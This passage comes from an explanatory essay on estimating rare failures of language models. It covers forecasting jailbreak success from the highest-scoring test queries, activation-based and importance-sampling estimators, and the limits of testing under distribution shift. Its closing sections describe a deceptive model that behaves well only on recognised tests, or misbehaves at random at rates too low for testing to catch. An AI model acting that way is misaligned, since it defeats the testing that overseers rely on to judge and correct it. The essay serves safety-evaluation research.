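which rises as p does. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a roughly straight line at the top end of many distributions. Extending the line gives the score of the worst query in a larger set.

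If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries divides the worst query's −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2 and the worst of 100 queries has −ln p = 8, which means it works about 0.03% of the time. The worst of 1,000 queries will then work about 2% of the time, the worst of 10,000 about 14%, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would have seen none that worked more than about 2% of the time, but could forecast that a deployment of 100,000 queries would include one that worked more than a third of the time.

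For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets, usually 10,000 to 90,000. They also tried a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table turns their average errors, which they give on a logarithmic scale, into typical factors:

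| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% figure and the typical error of a factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The average error was less than two percentage points, so the large factors mostly involve tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

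These tests mostly measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, which is closer to what a developer cares about. The average error for the worst query in that test was 17 percentage points.

The last row of the table shows a risk that a tester would miss by looking only for one very effective query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, no single query is much use to an attacker, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will work. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when each query was unlikely to succeed.

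Jones and colleagues' method extrapolates a trend, so it can't predict a failure that has no gradual warning signs. In Christiano's example, a model turns harmful only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Such a model could have an elicitation probability of practically zero on every other query. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme end of the distribution, and that a fit to ten values depends on which queries the set happens to include.

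Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test set, whereas commercial models answer billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. They expect the trend to continue, but when they used their forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, they found a slight tendency to overestimate, which grew as they extrapolated further.

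Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that takes less. It alters the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered model, and corrects for the change by importance sampling. The method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Sampling the unaltered model 500 times would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

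Jones and colleagues see forecasting as an alternative to searching for failures by optimisation. They think an optimised search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. A forecast avoids the first problem because it starts from queries drawn at random from a distribution chosen in advance, though that distribution still has to resemble real use.

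### Estimating without an example

We can sometimes know how often a system will fail without being able to make it fail. In an example from Ziegler and colleagues, someone inspects a model's weights and notices that it will misbehave whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking number computed from the text, begins with 80 zeros in binary. Finding such an input by trial and error would be extremely hard, but the probability that a given input has such a hash is easy to calculate as 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴.

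At a billion inputs a day, the expected wait for such a failure would be about three trillion years, although Ziegler and colleagues suggest that one could still occur in a large deployment. A developer could reasonably ignore this failure in ordinary use, based on this calculation rather than an impression that the trigger looks odd.

The Alignment Research Center wants to make such calculations possible for real models. It imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything catastrophic, such as a doomsday device, and a detector that recognises catastrophic suggestions. The detector turns each suggestion into a list of numbers and raises an alarm if the result is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Researchers examine the assistant and find, for each direction, a feature of its internal activity that would make the result too large. If each feature is active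 on 1 input in 100, the estimated probability of an alarm is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Testing could not directly measure a probability that small, but calculating it requires only the frequency of each feature, which could be estimated from a few thousand inputs.

Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the features are independent. If all 20 respond to the same thing in the input, the true probability that they are active together is 10⁻². Even if only one input in a million activates them all, the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³⁴. Features that work together to produce a useful answer may well be active at the same times, so the exponent does not measure how safe the assistant is.

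The Center hopes to find the causes that features share and take them into account. It illustrates this with logic problems. Suppose a problem has 20 conditions, each true for seven-eighths of all possible settings of its variables. If the conditions were independent, a random setting would satisfy all 20 about 7% of the time. But if one variable makes every condition true whenever it is true, a random setting will satisfy all 20 at least 50% of the time. A person who notices that variable can treat its two values as separate cases and assume independence only within each.

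Researchers can make the same error if they estimate a network's behaviour one layer at a time. If two layers compute the same complicated yes-or-no answer, the answers always agree. But researchers who have lost track of how the answers were computed will treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance that they agree.

The Center accepts that accurately calculating the probability of a rare failure is computationally infeasible in general, but argues that rough estimates may be enough. It reasons that catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident, while a model that deliberately looks for chances to take them would do so far more often. This approach depends on a detector that the model can't reliably fool, which the Center does not yet know how to build. When the Center wrote this, its methods had also not outperformed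 importance sampling.

### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. A transformer predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and each test asked how often a particular unlikely token would be the model's first choice. The researchers used harmless tokens whose true probabilities they could measure by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

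The importance sampling methods changed the random inputs to favour those that pushed the model towards the chosen token. The other methods, called activation extrapolation, used ordinary inputs and extrapolated from the model's internal activity or its output scores. The more sophisticated of these split the internal activity on each input into two parts, then recombined parts from different inputs.

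Suppose, as an analogy, that water comes over a sea wall when the tide plus the storm surge exceeds a certain height, and that engineers have measured both on 1,000 days. They may never have seen a flood, but they can combine every tide with every surge to make a million imaginary days and count the floods among them. Similarly, 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The calculation assumes that tides and surges are independent, so it would underestimate the risk of flooding if large surges tended to come with high tides.

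Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling usually gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling, like a red team, needs to find inputs that produce the rare output. Activation extrapolation interests Wu and Hilton partly because it may still work when nobody can find such an input.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. They also question how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. An estimate of zero would have received an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer would not know the true probabilities and could not make this adjustment, so importance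 sampling may do worse in practice than in Wu and Hilton's comparison.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of internal activity patterns, keeps those that come closest to producing the chosen token, copies them, and alters the copies slightly. It then repeats these steps with a stricter standard each time. If a tenth of the patterns pass at each stage and the token appears after nine stages, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁹, or 1 in a billion. With 1,000 patterns per stage, this takes thousands of patterns instead of billions. But the altered patterns come from a statistical model of the network's activity, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of that model.

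The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu weighed the errors. When they treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method could do better, because it tended to overestimate. They suggest that a developer worried about catastrophes may prefer this bias. But the bias probably comes from wrongly assuming independence, and in another model the same mistake could make the estimates too low, as it would for the sea wall.

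Except for some forms of importance sampling, these methods need access to the model's internal activity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that testers can query but not inspect.

### When tests do not match use

A failure rate holds only for a particular distribution of inputs, as KataGo's weakness to rings of stones showed. If someone publishes a prompt that makes a model fail, and the prompt's share of queries rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, a previously accurate estimate of how often it causes failures will be too low by a factor of 1,000.

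Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such shifts. Their simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release to update the forecast. Developers could also report how often the model fails in each kind of situation, which would let them recalculate the total when the mix of situations changes.

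Testers can prepare for shifts by widening the distribution, for example by adding random changes to ordinary inputs. The Alignment Research Center points out that a wide enough distribution is certain to include any catastrophic inputs that exist, but that these may be highly unrealistic. The estimated rate would then be a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use.

Evaluation awareness also weakens a clean record. If a model recognises a share r of the tests, always behaves well in those, and treats all real use as real, only the other tests provide evidence, so the 95% limit after n clean trials is

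3 / ((1 − r) n).

If the model recognises 99% of a million tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million. That means up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses instead of 300. Developers rarely know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they can't tell which limit applies. Neither running more tests of the same kind nor extrapolating from the existing ones solves this problem.

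A deceptive model could escape detection without recognising tests. Ziegler described to Filan how it could misbehave at random, at a rate low enough to go unnoticed in training but high enough to matter in use. At a rate of 1 in 100 million, it would have a 99% chance of getting through a million tests without a failure, but would fail about ten times in a billion uses.

The Alignment Research Center thinks that accurate estimates of very small probabilities could expose both kinds of model. Even a model that is extremely good at recognising tests should sometimes make a mistake. If it mistook one test in 10 million for real use and then did something catastrophic, a million tests would probably not reveal this, but its probability of catastrophic behaviour would still be far higher than a harmless model's. The exception is a model that waits for a specific event that testers can't foresee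 or imitate. Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, estimated probabilities as small as 1 in 10 million, but only for single tokens in transformers with at most four layers.
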